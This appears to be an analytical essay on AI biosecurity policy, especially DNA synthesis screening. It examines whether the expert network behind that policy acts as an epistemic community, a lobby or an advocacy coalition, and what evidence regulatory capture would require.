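# Expert network or interest group? Epistemic communities and regulatory capture in AI biosecurity policy

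## The experts, the policies and the question

AI biosecurity policy is a young field. It covers the rules, guidance and tests that governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from making biological weapons easier to build. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, held in March 2026. It describes the intersection of AI and biology as a "boutique issue" two years before the workshop and "center stage" by the time it was held. Throughout this period, a fairly small network of specialists from think tanks, universities, non-profits and groups that test AI models has advised governments on the danger. "Biosecurity expert network" is a neutral name for them.

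### How AI might help an attacker

One fear is that a person with a motive but little training could ask a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude to explain a step or work out why an experiment had failed. Specialists use the term "uplift" for the increase in a person's ability to complete a harmful task that comes from using an AI system. Because much textbook biology is already online, the comparison with internet access alone matters. In a February 2026 paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues therefore asked whether language models let novices "perform better than with internet-only resources".

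For years the usual reply to this fear was that the work requires tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that nobody learns from a book. SecureBio, a non-profit in Boston, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to test for such knowledge. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, explained the test on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A typical question describes or pictures an experiment that has gone wrong and asks why. It may offer ten answers, one to five of them right, and a candidate must find all the right ones to score. Virologists who answered only questions within their declared expertise got 22%. Teams of experts reached about 40%, and OpenAI's best model of early 2025 about 45%.

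Moulange concludes that tacit knowledge can no longer count as a permanent barrier, but grants that hands-on skills are hard to measure with a written test. This is a large concession, because uplift depends on what a novice can do with a model's help, and a high score shows only that the model can answer questions experts find hard. The Livermore participants added that a weapon also needs storage, transport and delivery, and they judged that the whole task would likely remain beyond individuals and small apocalyptic groups.

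Unlike chatbots, the AI models called biological design tools train on DNA, RNA or protein data and produce sequences or structures. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in the United States, continues a stretch of DNA much as a chatbot continues a sentence. These tools mainly help people who already have the training to judge and test the output, so the worry is less about how many people could attempt an attack than about how much harm a skilled team or a state could do.

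The evidence on design tools comes from both laboratory work and computer tests. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes work from Stanford and the Arc Institute, published in *Science* in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. An earlier *Science* paper, from October 2025, bears more directly on policy. Its researchers used design tools to rework proteins of concern, and some of the altered sequences got past the software DNA suppliers use to check orders, though nobody showed that the altered proteins would have been dangerous. Accounts of that study differ. Moulange said on the podcast that the team sent its designs to synthesis companies and "got them through", while the Hindustan Times describes only computer-based tests and adds that the screening companies shipped fixes before publication.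 The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit that co-wrote the paper, also presents it as a finding about screening software, which favours the Hindustan Times' account.

### Testing models and screening DNA

Model testing means giving an AI system questions or tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, because running the real experiments would be unethical. Developers and governments can use the results to judge what safeguards the system needs. SecureBio, which writes many of these tests, said in *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) that OpenAI and Meta had cited three of its benchmarks in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. It had also built a test of whether chatbots and AI agents can operate biological design tools for a user. If they can, the two fears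 become harder to separate, because a novice could gain some of the specialist's skill as well as access to the specialist's software.

Governments now have their own testers. Steph Guerra, a biologist by training, worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, where she built up the US government's capacity to evaluate models for national security risks. She described the work on *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from RAND, the research organisation she has since joined.

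Synthesis screening happens later, when a sequence on a computer becomes physical material. Laboratories buy much of their DNA from commercial suppliers, and some print it themselves on benchtop machines. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his synthetic DNA company screens orders. The company compares an order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the order.

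Screening can catch a dangerous DNA order whether the design came from a textbook, a chatbot or a design tool, which is why Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, treat synthesis as the main chokepoint. But comparing orders with known threats works less well on sequences unlike anything known, and AI is good at producing those. People can also obtain or alter a pathogen without using a DNA supplier.

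### Who the experts are

The network is best understood as two overlapping groups. The older group consists of biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit with a biology programme, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, along with university scholars of arms control. Their agenda long predates the current alarm about AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. In December 2006 a federal advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended common screening standards, checks on customers, and a rule tying federal research money to the use of compliant suppliers. The federal government adopted the last of these in 2024.

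The newer group comes from AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI. It includes SecureBio, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND's technology and security staff, and fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in US government offices and think tanks. These organisations tend to work by measuring AI systems. SecureBio writes benchmarks, and RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience jointly publish an index that rates biological AI tools by capability, accessibility and maturity.

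The two groups often meet. RAND and NTI jointly held a workshop for biosecurity experts and AI developers in Paris on 11 February 2025. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports on it. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists members from RAND, IBBIS and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, as well as from Google DeepMind and the DNA maker Twist Bioscience. It also lists a biosecurity scholar from Tianjin University, so the circle is not entirely Western or made up only of campaigners. The newsletter that carried SecureBio's news gathers reports from more than a dozen old and new organisations, which its editors call "our community". Three authors at RAND even wrote the history of DNA screening, the older group's cause.

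Despite this overlap, the experts have not all read the same evidence. Moulange complains that he keeps meeting experts in biosecurity or security studies who cite tacit knowledge as an insurmountable barrier and have never heard of the Virology Capabilities Test. Whatever the test's merits, the experts as a whole do not yet form one body of opinion.

This matters because people often use evidence about one group to argue against the other, and it usually doesn't apply. A donor's worry about AI, and funding of chatbot tests, is no reason to distrust a screening proposal from 2006. Likewise, the older specialists' long record on DNA synthesis doesn't make anyone's forecast of what a chatbot will do for a novice more reliable. The doubts at Livermore are relevant to the fear about chatbots, but they barely change the case for checking DNA orders, since skilled people and states place orders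 too.

### The policies since October 2023

Policy activity on synthesis screening has risen steeply. Mehta and Hopkins count 3 US federal actions between 2006 and 2018 and 18 in the four years from 2022, though their count includes letters, reports and bills that Congress has not passed. Most of the entries below dated up to February 2026 come from their tables. The list leaves out general AI laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, which affect model testing but not DNA synthesis.

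- 30 October 2023, US: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, which sets a federal screening framework in motion.
- 29 April 2024, US: the White House issues the framework as a condition of federal life sciences funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records.
- 8 October 2024, UK: the government publishes voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and their customers.
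- January 2025, US: President Trump withdraws Executive Order 14110.
- 5 May 2025, US: Trump signs Executive Order 14292, which tells agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework.
- July 2025, US: the administration's AI Action Plan backs gene synthesis screening, a point that AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* stresses.
- 16 December 2025, EU: the European Commission proposes a biotechnology act that would oblige every seller of synthetic DNA in the Union to screen.
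- 29 January 2026, US: Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduce S. 3741, which would extend mandatory screening to private buyers.
- 11 February 2026, California: Assemblymember Marc Berman introduces a state screening bill, AB 1864.
- July 2026, US: the White House restricts "dangerous gain-of-function" research and some research abroad, according to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*.
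- Autumn 2026, UK: the government sets up an AI Biosecurity Lab with public money and commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, the Hindustan Times reports.
- 5 November 2026, US: the White House replaces the 2024 framework with a new national policy, NSTM-6, which comes fully into force in October 2027.

NSTM-6 is the strictest American rule so far, and it came 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the terms. Anyone who takes federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with NIST-verified software. (The 2024 framework started at 200, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's compliance guide.) Suppliers must also verify their customers' identities,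 report any order that the screening flags, and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose a grant immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and a later administration can rewrite it.

Three specialists gave the policy a measured welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but regretted that it reaches only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spent on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which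 would also help against a natural pandemic.

### Knowledge or organisation

The central recommendation on DNA screening was in writing sixteen years before ChatGPT, and administrations of both American parties have since taken it up. To a sympathetic reader, it looks as if specialists saw a problem early and waited for officials to catch up.

A suspicious reader would start with how organised the supporters of screening are. On 6 November 2026, the day after the White House issued NSTM-6, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) restated the "victory conditions" that Sentinel Bio has proposed for the whole field by 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. These include more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screening both orders and customers, and 90% of providers spotting dangerous sequences in realistic trials. In June, scientists, technologists,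 security experts and former White House officials signed a public appeal for mandatory screening, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes. Companies want the rule as well. Gammack writes that suppliers who skip screening may win the orders that careful firms turn away, so a law that binds everyone would protect his business as well as the public. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour such a law, warn that large firms can bear its costs more easily than small ones and so stand to gain from it.

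These facts alone don't show which reading is right, because experts also organise and a company can profit from a sound rule. The question is whether these people persuaded officials because they knew something, or prevailed because they were organised, funded and useful to companies. Both explanations can be checked against what the experts believed, what they did when results went against them, who paid them and who benefited.

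## What an epistemic community is and how to recognise one

The political scientist Peter Haas made the best-known attempt to distinguish a network of experts from a lobby. In 1992 he edited a special issue of the journal *International Organization* on how expert networks influence agreements between countries. He called such a network an "epistemic community", a term from sociology.

### The definition

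Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals who have recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. The members can come from different disciplines, and they don't have to be natural scientists. They do have to share four things:

- principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs, their account of what produces the problem and so of what a given policy would do about it;
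- validity tests, the standards by which they decide which evidence counts;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

One of his own cases is the community that formed around protecting the ozone layer. A member would want to protect the environment, believe that certain industrial chemicals destroy ozone, judge new claims by the standards of atmospheric science, and work for limits on the chemicals. Someone who had only the scientific beliefs would be an atmospheric scientist but not a member of the community. Similarly, economists as a whole are a profession, but a school such as the Keynesians can be an epistemic community if its members work together on projects that follow from their shared views.

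A weak point in the definition is that the group sets its own validity tests. Ernst Haas, Peter's father and an earlier user of the term, expected such communities to subject their beliefs to tests that outsiders also accept. Peter required only internal tests, partly because he doubted that outsiders could recognise or apply them. A group with lax standards can therefore qualify, as long as its members all apply those standards and others still regard them as experts.

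### From uncertainty to influence

The theory has three stages, which Haas calls uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

An epistemic community's influence starts when officials face a problem they don't understand well enough to predict what their choices will do. They may not notice this until a crisis or some other shock disrupts their habits and makes them seek advice, as often happens. Sometimes experts cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the news. Uncertainty gives experts a chance to persuade leaders because it weakens the usual guides to political behaviour. Leaders who can't tell how an issue will develop can't easily tell who their allies are or which position will keep them in power, and their standard procedures may not fit the case.

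Officials in this position need data, but they also need someone to explain how a process works, how it connects with other problems and what would follow from acting or not acting. Experts who provide that explanation can change what a government thinks its own interests are. They can also narrow the options by pointing out which ones would fail if their account of the causes is right, though officials still make the decision. Haas expects this influence to be greatest where a government is regulating something for the first time and its leaders hold no strong views.

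Advice of this kind outlasts the crisis that prompted it when members of the community take posts in ministries, regulators and advisory bodies, where they can build their view into routine work. Adler and Haas (1992) conclude in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, the closing article of the special issue, that the influence of these communities persists mainly through the institutions they help to create.

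Haas accepts that the distribution of power between countries limits what experts can achieve. In the special issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War. Haas takes from that study that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict.

### Telling experts from lobbyists

Haas separates epistemic communities from other groups with two grids, one for beliefs and one for knowledge and interests. The table below combines them.

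| Group | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Common interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Yes |
| Interest groups and social movements | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Yes |
| Disciplines and professions | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | No |
| Legislators and government agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | No |
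| Coalitions of agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Yes |

Some of these distinctions are easy to defend. Haas argues that an agency works largely to protect its mission and budget, while members of an epistemic community who take jobs there use the agency's power for aims they already held. Epistemic communities are harder to distinguish from interest groups, because members of an interest group can also share causal beliefs. Anti-smoking campaigners, for example, agree that smoking causes cancer. The grid doesn't show whether such people support their policy because of the causal belief or would support it anyway.

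Haas offers a test of conduct, the withdrawal criterion, for telling an epistemic community from an interest group. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if they found anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would not. In a 1990 book he put it less starkly, writing that the experts "would retract their advice or suspend judgement" (quoted in Dunlop 2011, *Epistemic Communities*, a review of two decades of research on the idea).

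Haas gives a few examples of people who stuck to their professional judgement when it was inconvenient. Atmospheric scientists employed by companies kept to their findings even when these conflicted with their employers' immediate economic needs. C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. A Catholic priest trained in carbon dating gave evidence against the claim that the Turin shroud was Christ's. These examples show that individuals can put evidence ahead of employer, party or faith, but they don't show a whole community giving up its advice, which is much more to expect.

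The criterion is also harder to apply than it looks. Haas allows that new information may set off intense debate within a community, whose members then refine their ideas and reach a new consensus. On Dunlop's reading, a community falls silent only when it can't settle a serious challenge by its own standards. Experts can therefore go on giving advice after a contrary result without failing the test, but they fail it if the result undermined the reason for their advice and the advice stayed the same.

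A few pages after stating the criterion, Haas writes that the ties between members give moral support to people whose views are sometimes unpopular, strengthen their commitment and inhibit them from recanting later. If that is right, the friendships and meetings that keep an epistemic community together also make it less likely to withdraw when it should. He doesn't say whether this effect is stronger than the willingness to withdraw that his criterion requires.

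### How to look for one

Haas calls his research method "straightforward but painstaking". It has six steps:

1. Identify the members. Their names tend to recur on lists of delegates and among the people who draft background reports or brief diplomats.
2. Establish their principled and causal beliefs from early publications, testimony to legislators, speeches, biographies and interviews. Where a field uses formal models, check whether the members' models contain the same key variables and equations.
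3. Trace what they did.
4. Show that they influenced decision makers at particular points in time.
5. Identify the credible alternatives that their influence ruled out.
6. Consider other explanations for what the decision makers did.

He also asks researchers to compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and to compare policy before, during and after its activity. Without these comparisons, it is hard to know whether a government followed the experts or would have done the same without them. Early publications are useful for a similar reason, since a belief that someone published before officials took an interest can't have been formed to suit those officials.

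Few scholars have done all this. Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's article, from 54 disciplines, but reported that scholars rarely identify a community by its four kinds of shared belief. More often they use the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice. Used that way, the term can't help anyone tell expertise from lobbying, because it already assumes that the group is offering expertise.

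### Three groups and the whales

Whaling shows how to tell apart groups that want to influence the same decisions. Governments regulate it through the International Whaling Commission, which adopted stricter procedures for managing catches in 1974 and a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (Peterson, 1992) identifies three groups outside government that competed to shape these decisions. The managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group. The cetologists, scientists who study whales, were an epistemic community. The environmentalists were an issue-based lobbying coalition.

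In the 1940s and 1950s the industry managers had the most influence, and the science was weak. John Gulland, a fisheries expert whom Peterson cites, recalled that in 1955 virtually nobody was making quantitative studies of whale stocks. The cetologists shaped particular policies only in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and after that the environmentalists became more influential than they were. A later account, *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019), gives much the same sequence. The commission began as a "whaling club", moved towards conservation partly because scientific advice improved, and became a protectionist body once the environmental movement had "hijacked" it, a word that shows little sympathy for the environmentalists.

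For a time, cetologists and environmentalists both wanted governments to restrict whaling, so an observer could have distinguished them by their reasons but not by their policy aims alone. A cetologist's advice depended on how many whales there were and how fast they bred. Some opponents of whaling also argued from the danger to the species, but a history of the negotiations hosted by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes a growing conviction that commercial whaling was inherently inhumane and should stop because it no longer met any human need. Evidence of healthier whale stocks would weaken the case for a ban based on stocks but not the argument from cruelty. That doesn't make the argument from cruelty a bad one, but cetologists had no special authority to settle it.

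Peterson's account also shows why Haas wants researchers to look for options that governments rejected. She finds that even when other groups were winning, the cetologists had enough influence to help block the most extreme policies, which were the most permissive ones in the early decades and the most protective ones later. A researcher who looked only at which group got the policy it wanted would have missed this influence.

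Putting experts in official posts did little to guarantee their influence. Remington Kellogg, the American commissioner from 1949 to 1968, was a trained cetologist, but the whaling industry still prevailed for most of his term. American power is a rival explanation for the outcomes in 1974 and 1982, when American efforts to make other countries comply were central. Scientists and campaigners may have shaped what the United States wanted, but its power was needed to make the rules effective.

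### How much disagreement a community can bear

No two nuclear-armed powers had fought a nuclear war that arms control experts could study. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that leaders' expectations about such a war came instead from theories and abstract models developed by an American epistemic community. The US government chose these ideas as the basis for its negotiations with the Soviet Union, where they also spread. The ideas became part of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited both countries' missile defences.

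A blog summary, *Adler: The Emergence of Cooperation* (2008), quotes passages in which Adler credits these experts with helping to think through American bargaining positions, proposing ways to verify compliance and suggesting the conditions under which a country could leave an agreement. The experts also took their ideas to the Soviet side.

Adler, however, describes the community as several factions that shared common ground against intellectual and policy rivals. Its members disagreed deeply about the purpose of arms control. *The purposes of arms control* (2018) distinguishes people who want disarmament from those who want stability between armed rivals and those who want an advantage for their own side. It argues that the creators and supporters of the ABM Treaty served all three purposes over the treaty's lifetime.

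Adler's case fits Haas's definition poorly. If the treaty's supporters wanted such different things, they did not share the principled beliefs that Haas requires. Having the same opponents is a weak substitute, because the members of any political alliance have that. At most, the case supports a looser standard, under which experts may disagree about ultimate aims if they agree on a causal claim specific enough to rule out some policies.

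Arms control theory seems to have met that standard. Thomas Schelling, one of its leading theorists, thought its basic aim was strategic stability between the superpowers. James Cameron of King's College London recounts that Schelling was content with the agreements of 1972 but complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks". Schelling could make this criticism only because the theory was specific enough for a policy to contradict it, rather than fitting every policy the community's members liked.

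Disagreement about the causal claim is more damaging. Haas observes that when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds. Dunlop gives the example of growth hormones for cattle, where European Union and United States experts read the same scientific evidence differently and each side used its own experts to justify its policy. Dunlop's other example is South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" formed around a rival account of AIDS, and both camps had a policy and members who could claim expertise.

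### Consensus, truth and convenient advice

None of this shows whether the experts are right. Haas writes that epistemic communities provide "consensual knowledge" but "do not necessarily generate truth", and he studies their influence, not whether their advice is correct. He thinks that nobody has direct access to reality and that a field can at most move towards more accurate beliefs over time, by testing claims against shared standards. Calling a network an epistemic community therefore does not endorse its forecasts, and a network can be honest, expert and influential and still be mistaken.

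Haas also accepts that money and careers affect what experts study, and he cites research on the influence of funding agencies' leanings and the prospect of promotion. He answers that experts' claim to special knowledge is suspect but "not irrevocably flawed", because the same pressures don't act on every field and informed study can expose the distortions. This is a reasonable general reply, but someone still has to do that study in each particular case.

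Another difficulty is that officials may ask for advice after deciding what to do. They may want experts to justify a policy, work out its details, gather support for it and take some of the blame if it fails. Haas sees this as an ordinary reason for consulting an epistemic community. He adds that experts called in for political reasons sometimes succeed in imposing their own views.

Dunlop uses this to distinguish two kinds of community. "Evolutionary" communities form on their own in universities and research institutes, and officials turn to them when they need help. "Governmental" communities consist of experts officials picked, either to justify a decision or to calm debate over an emotive issue. Her examples include the committee under Jacques Delors that worked out how Europe could form a monetary union, a goal political leaders had already chosen.

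She suggests asking separately who controls the knowledge that goes into a policy and who controls its objectives. A community can strongly influence how a government does something while having almost no influence over whether it does it. Dates can help distinguish the two. If officials announced the goal before they consulted the experts, the experts are unlikely to have persuaded them to adopt it, although they may have made it workable or changed its form.

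### What Cross and Dunlop change

Mai'a Cross, another political scientist, thinks scholars have wasted effort on whether epistemic communities exist in a given case and should ask how strong they are. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) proposes that more cohesive communities are likely to have more influence. She would measure cohesion by how rigorously the profession selects and trains its members, how often and how informally they meet, whether they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. One of her examples is ambassadors to the European Union. Their governments give them instructions and can punish them for disobeying, but their common culture leads them to look for agreement and then persuade their governments to accept it.

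Cross also departs from Haas on uncertainty, which she regards as the normal condition of international politics. A crisis may make officials more likely to consult experts, but it doesn't necessarily make the experts more likely to succeed, and a group may need to have earned its reputation beforehand to get a hearing. She also thinks epistemic communities can exist inside government, if their members act as a group in ways that go beyond their formal jobs. To judge this, she suggests asking whether they knew each other before, trained together, meet outside work and produce more than their official roles require.

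These questions are good for finding a network and judging its strength, but much less useful for deciding what kind of network it is. Lobbyists also meet often, train together and develop a common culture, and scholars of regulatory capture treat close social ties as a possible channel of undue influence. Cross still separates epistemic communities from lobbyists by requiring that an epistemic community's policy goals come from its expert knowledge and not from some other motive. Friendship and frequent meetings are not evidence that a network meets this condition.

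Dunlop is readier to treat the experts themselves as interested parties. They may have no direct financial stake, but they take part voluntarily, out of social and political conviction, and they have a long-term stake in the knowledge they produce. They may also compete with others for control of a field. Dunlop adds that officials can learn from experts in different ways. They may update their beliefs on the evidence, come to share the experts' outlook through long contact, use expertise strategically, seek the legitimacy it confers, or take advice out of habit. In her study of growth hormones, European Commission officials first used their experts strategically and later adopted the experts' way of thinking, so examining only one of these periods would have given a misleading picture of the relationship.

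### Advocacy coalitions

Experts seldom win by themselves. In a commentary for the 1992 special issue, James Sebenius argued that an epistemic community starts with a "natural coalition" of people who share its beliefs and has to bargain with others to build a "winning coalition". Having allies needn't corrupt the community. Adler and Haas report that the ecologists in Haas's study of Mediterranean pollution drew up a programme with enough in it for other groups to gain from supporting it. The ecologists' own beliefs didn't depend on those gains.

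Paul Sabatier, a scholar of public policy, developed the idea of the advocacy coalition to study lasting alliances of officials, experts, campaigners and firms held together by shared beliefs about policy. The members don't need the same expertise or standards of evidence. A scientist, a senator's aide and a company director can all belong to one if they want broadly the same policy and work together for it over the years.

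Dunlop notes that studies of experts and interest groups working together most often use Sabatier's framework, and she regrets this because the experts then get little attention in their own right. But she also credits Sabatier with considering how much weight each belief carries relative to the others, whereas Haas lists four kinds of belief without saying which matters most. An analyst who knows the weights can ask which beliefs the members would give up first.

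A group of experts that seems neither detached enough to meet Haas's definition nor self-serving enough to be a lobby may be part of an advocacy coalition. If evidence discredits the causal belief behind its advice, an epistemic community should revise the advice or stop giving it. An advocacy coalition can keep pursuing the same policy, because some of its members had other reasons for wanting it. Its experts may behave as Haas predicts, and fall silent or change their minds, while the officials, campaigners and firms continue. To see the difference, a researcher has to follow individual members as well as the coalition's public position.

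## What regulatory capture is and what counts as proof of it

An advocacy coalition can include companies that would profit from the rule it supports. If those companies shape the rule in ways that benefit them and harm the public, economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture. People often make this accusation on weak evidence, so scholars have had to work out what would prove it.

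### Why an industry might want rules

Companies often complain about regulation, but the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that they also seek it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his central claim, that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit.

A government can protect established firms from competition in ways they can't manage themselves, such as requiring a licence, which keeps newcomers out, or setting a price that nobody may undercut. Because only a few firms share the gain, each has good reason to hire lobbyists and donate to campaigns, while hardly any of the millions of customers who share the cost lose enough to make organising worthwhile. Politicians who need money and votes therefore hear more from the firms. Two of Stigler's examples were occupational licensing, which limits how many people can enter a trade, and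 state limits on the weight of trucks, which helped the railways that competed with them.

Later economists refined the idea that firms in effect buy policy. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes models in which several groups compete for influence, and others in which a firm threatens officials with political or legal retaliation instead of rewarding them. In a 2006 review, Ernesto Dal Bó, who helped develop the idea of capture by threat, distinguished a narrow sense of "capture", in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them, from a broad sense, in which special interests of any kind influence any form of government intervention.

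Stigler also proposed detecting capture by working out who gains and who loses from a policy, because he thought that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". This method has caused much of the later trouble in proving capture. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation leaves some people richer and others poorer, so researchers who look for winners will find them even where there was no capture.

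### An invented example of an entry barrier

Suppose a government requires every company that develops AI models to run annual safety tests, which cost 10 million dollars a year whatever the company's size. The tests would cost a developer with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars 0.05 per cent of that revenue. They would cost a developer with revenue of 50 million dollars 20 per cent, a share 400 times as large. The smaller developer would lose money if its profit had been less than 20 per cent of revenue before the requirement.

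The large firm has to pay too, so it won't automatically want the duty. It gains only if having fewer competitors brings it more than 10 million dollars a year in extra profit. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs more than 50 million dollars a year in new sales, which is more than the small firm's entire revenue. Driving out one such rival therefore wouldn't be profitable, but driving out ten might be, as might keeping out a newcomer that would have grown large.

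The barrier exists because the cost is fixed. A charge of 0.05 per cent of revenue would cost the small firm only 25,000 dollars, and if the government ran the tests at its own expense, the firm would pay nothing. An exemption for firms with revenue below 500 million dollars would also spare the small firm, but a firm just above that threshold would still pay 2 per cent of its revenue.

This arithmetic does not show that anyone captured the government. The figures would be the same if the tests prevented a catastrophe and the large firm had opposed them. Mehta and Hopkins's warning about large DNA suppliers is also about who would gain from the rule, not who wrote it or why.

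Economists have sometimes inferred capture from too little evidence. W. Kip Viscusi wrote in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes to American limits on workplace cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He presumed that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because American institutions make any rule hard to change, or because the public likes it.

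### What it takes to prove capture

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen in the text of a law or in the way officials apply it. Anyone who claims that it has happened should do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could show to be wrong;
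- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, and that its action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

In his chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* in the same book, Carpenter observes that several generations of scholars have offered evidence of partial associations or correlations, which falls well short of this standard.

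Some people define the public interest as what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, and others as whatever an economist's cost-benefit analysis favors. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these definitions and ask only that a critic commit to one and defend it. For example, if the hypothetical testing duty applied to 20 companies, it would cost 200 million dollars a year, and a critic might hold that it serves the public only if it prevents more than that in expected harm each year. But when a kind of catastrophe has never happened, estimates of that harm come largely from the experts whose influence the critic wants to judge.

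The requirement of intent and action rules out much familiar evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. He wrote that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that as the commission aged it would increasingly take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss argue that it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected the commission to side with the railroads. They also argue that motive alone is not proof, quoting a P. D. James character who says that every death would look suspicious to someone who considered only motive.

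*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book in the New Rambler Review, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss partly admit this. The closest they come to a clear case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline business until it was abolished. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulators had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated. Even in the board's case, Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove that the airlines' own actions caused its decisions.

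They accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases, and think false accusations are currently the more common mistake. That is a reasonable choice for scholars, but it favours companies that lobby in private, because they leave little for a researcher to find. A failure to prove capture is therefore only weak evidence that none took place.

A rule may be worth keeping even if capture is proven. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, and weak if special interests have made the rule less useful but it still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is common. A critic could show that DNA suppliers had changed a screening law to their advantage and still have good reason to amend the law rather than repeal it.

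### Capture that weakens rules

In Stigler's account, industries wanted more regulation. In corrosive capture, which Carpenter and Moss think has caused most of the alarm in recent decades, an industry gets less regulation than the public interest or the law calls for. Legislators may dilute a bill, or an agency may write a lenient rule or fail to enforce a strict one. In one of their examples of officials weakening rules, two US federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that states could not apply their own mortgage laws to federally supervised lenders. Banks have also chosen their markets or legal form to come under the least demanding regulator.

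Carpenter and Moss suggest that firms unite more easily behind this kind of campaign. Lower compliance costs help nearly all of them, whereas an entry barrier helps some and harms others. A company can also pursue both aims at once. In the invented example, the large developer might support the testing duty and then persuade the agency to accept a summary written by its own staff instead of the test results. It would keep the barrier against rivals and escape most of the scrutiny.

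The remedy therefore depends on the kind of capture. Stigler's followers tended to recommend deregulation, which makes sense if established firms use a rule to keep others out. If firms have weakened a rule, abolishing it would remove the constraints that remain, and it may be better to replace it with a stricter one.

### Influence without bribes

A company can change officials' minds without paying or threatening them. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through shared identity, status and social ties. Officials are more likely to accept an argument from someone they see as part of their own group, someone they admire, or someone they know and will meet again. Over time they may adopt the industry's view of problems without noticing. Kwak applied the idea to banking, where many regulators before the 2008 crisis shared the banks' confidence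 in financial markets.

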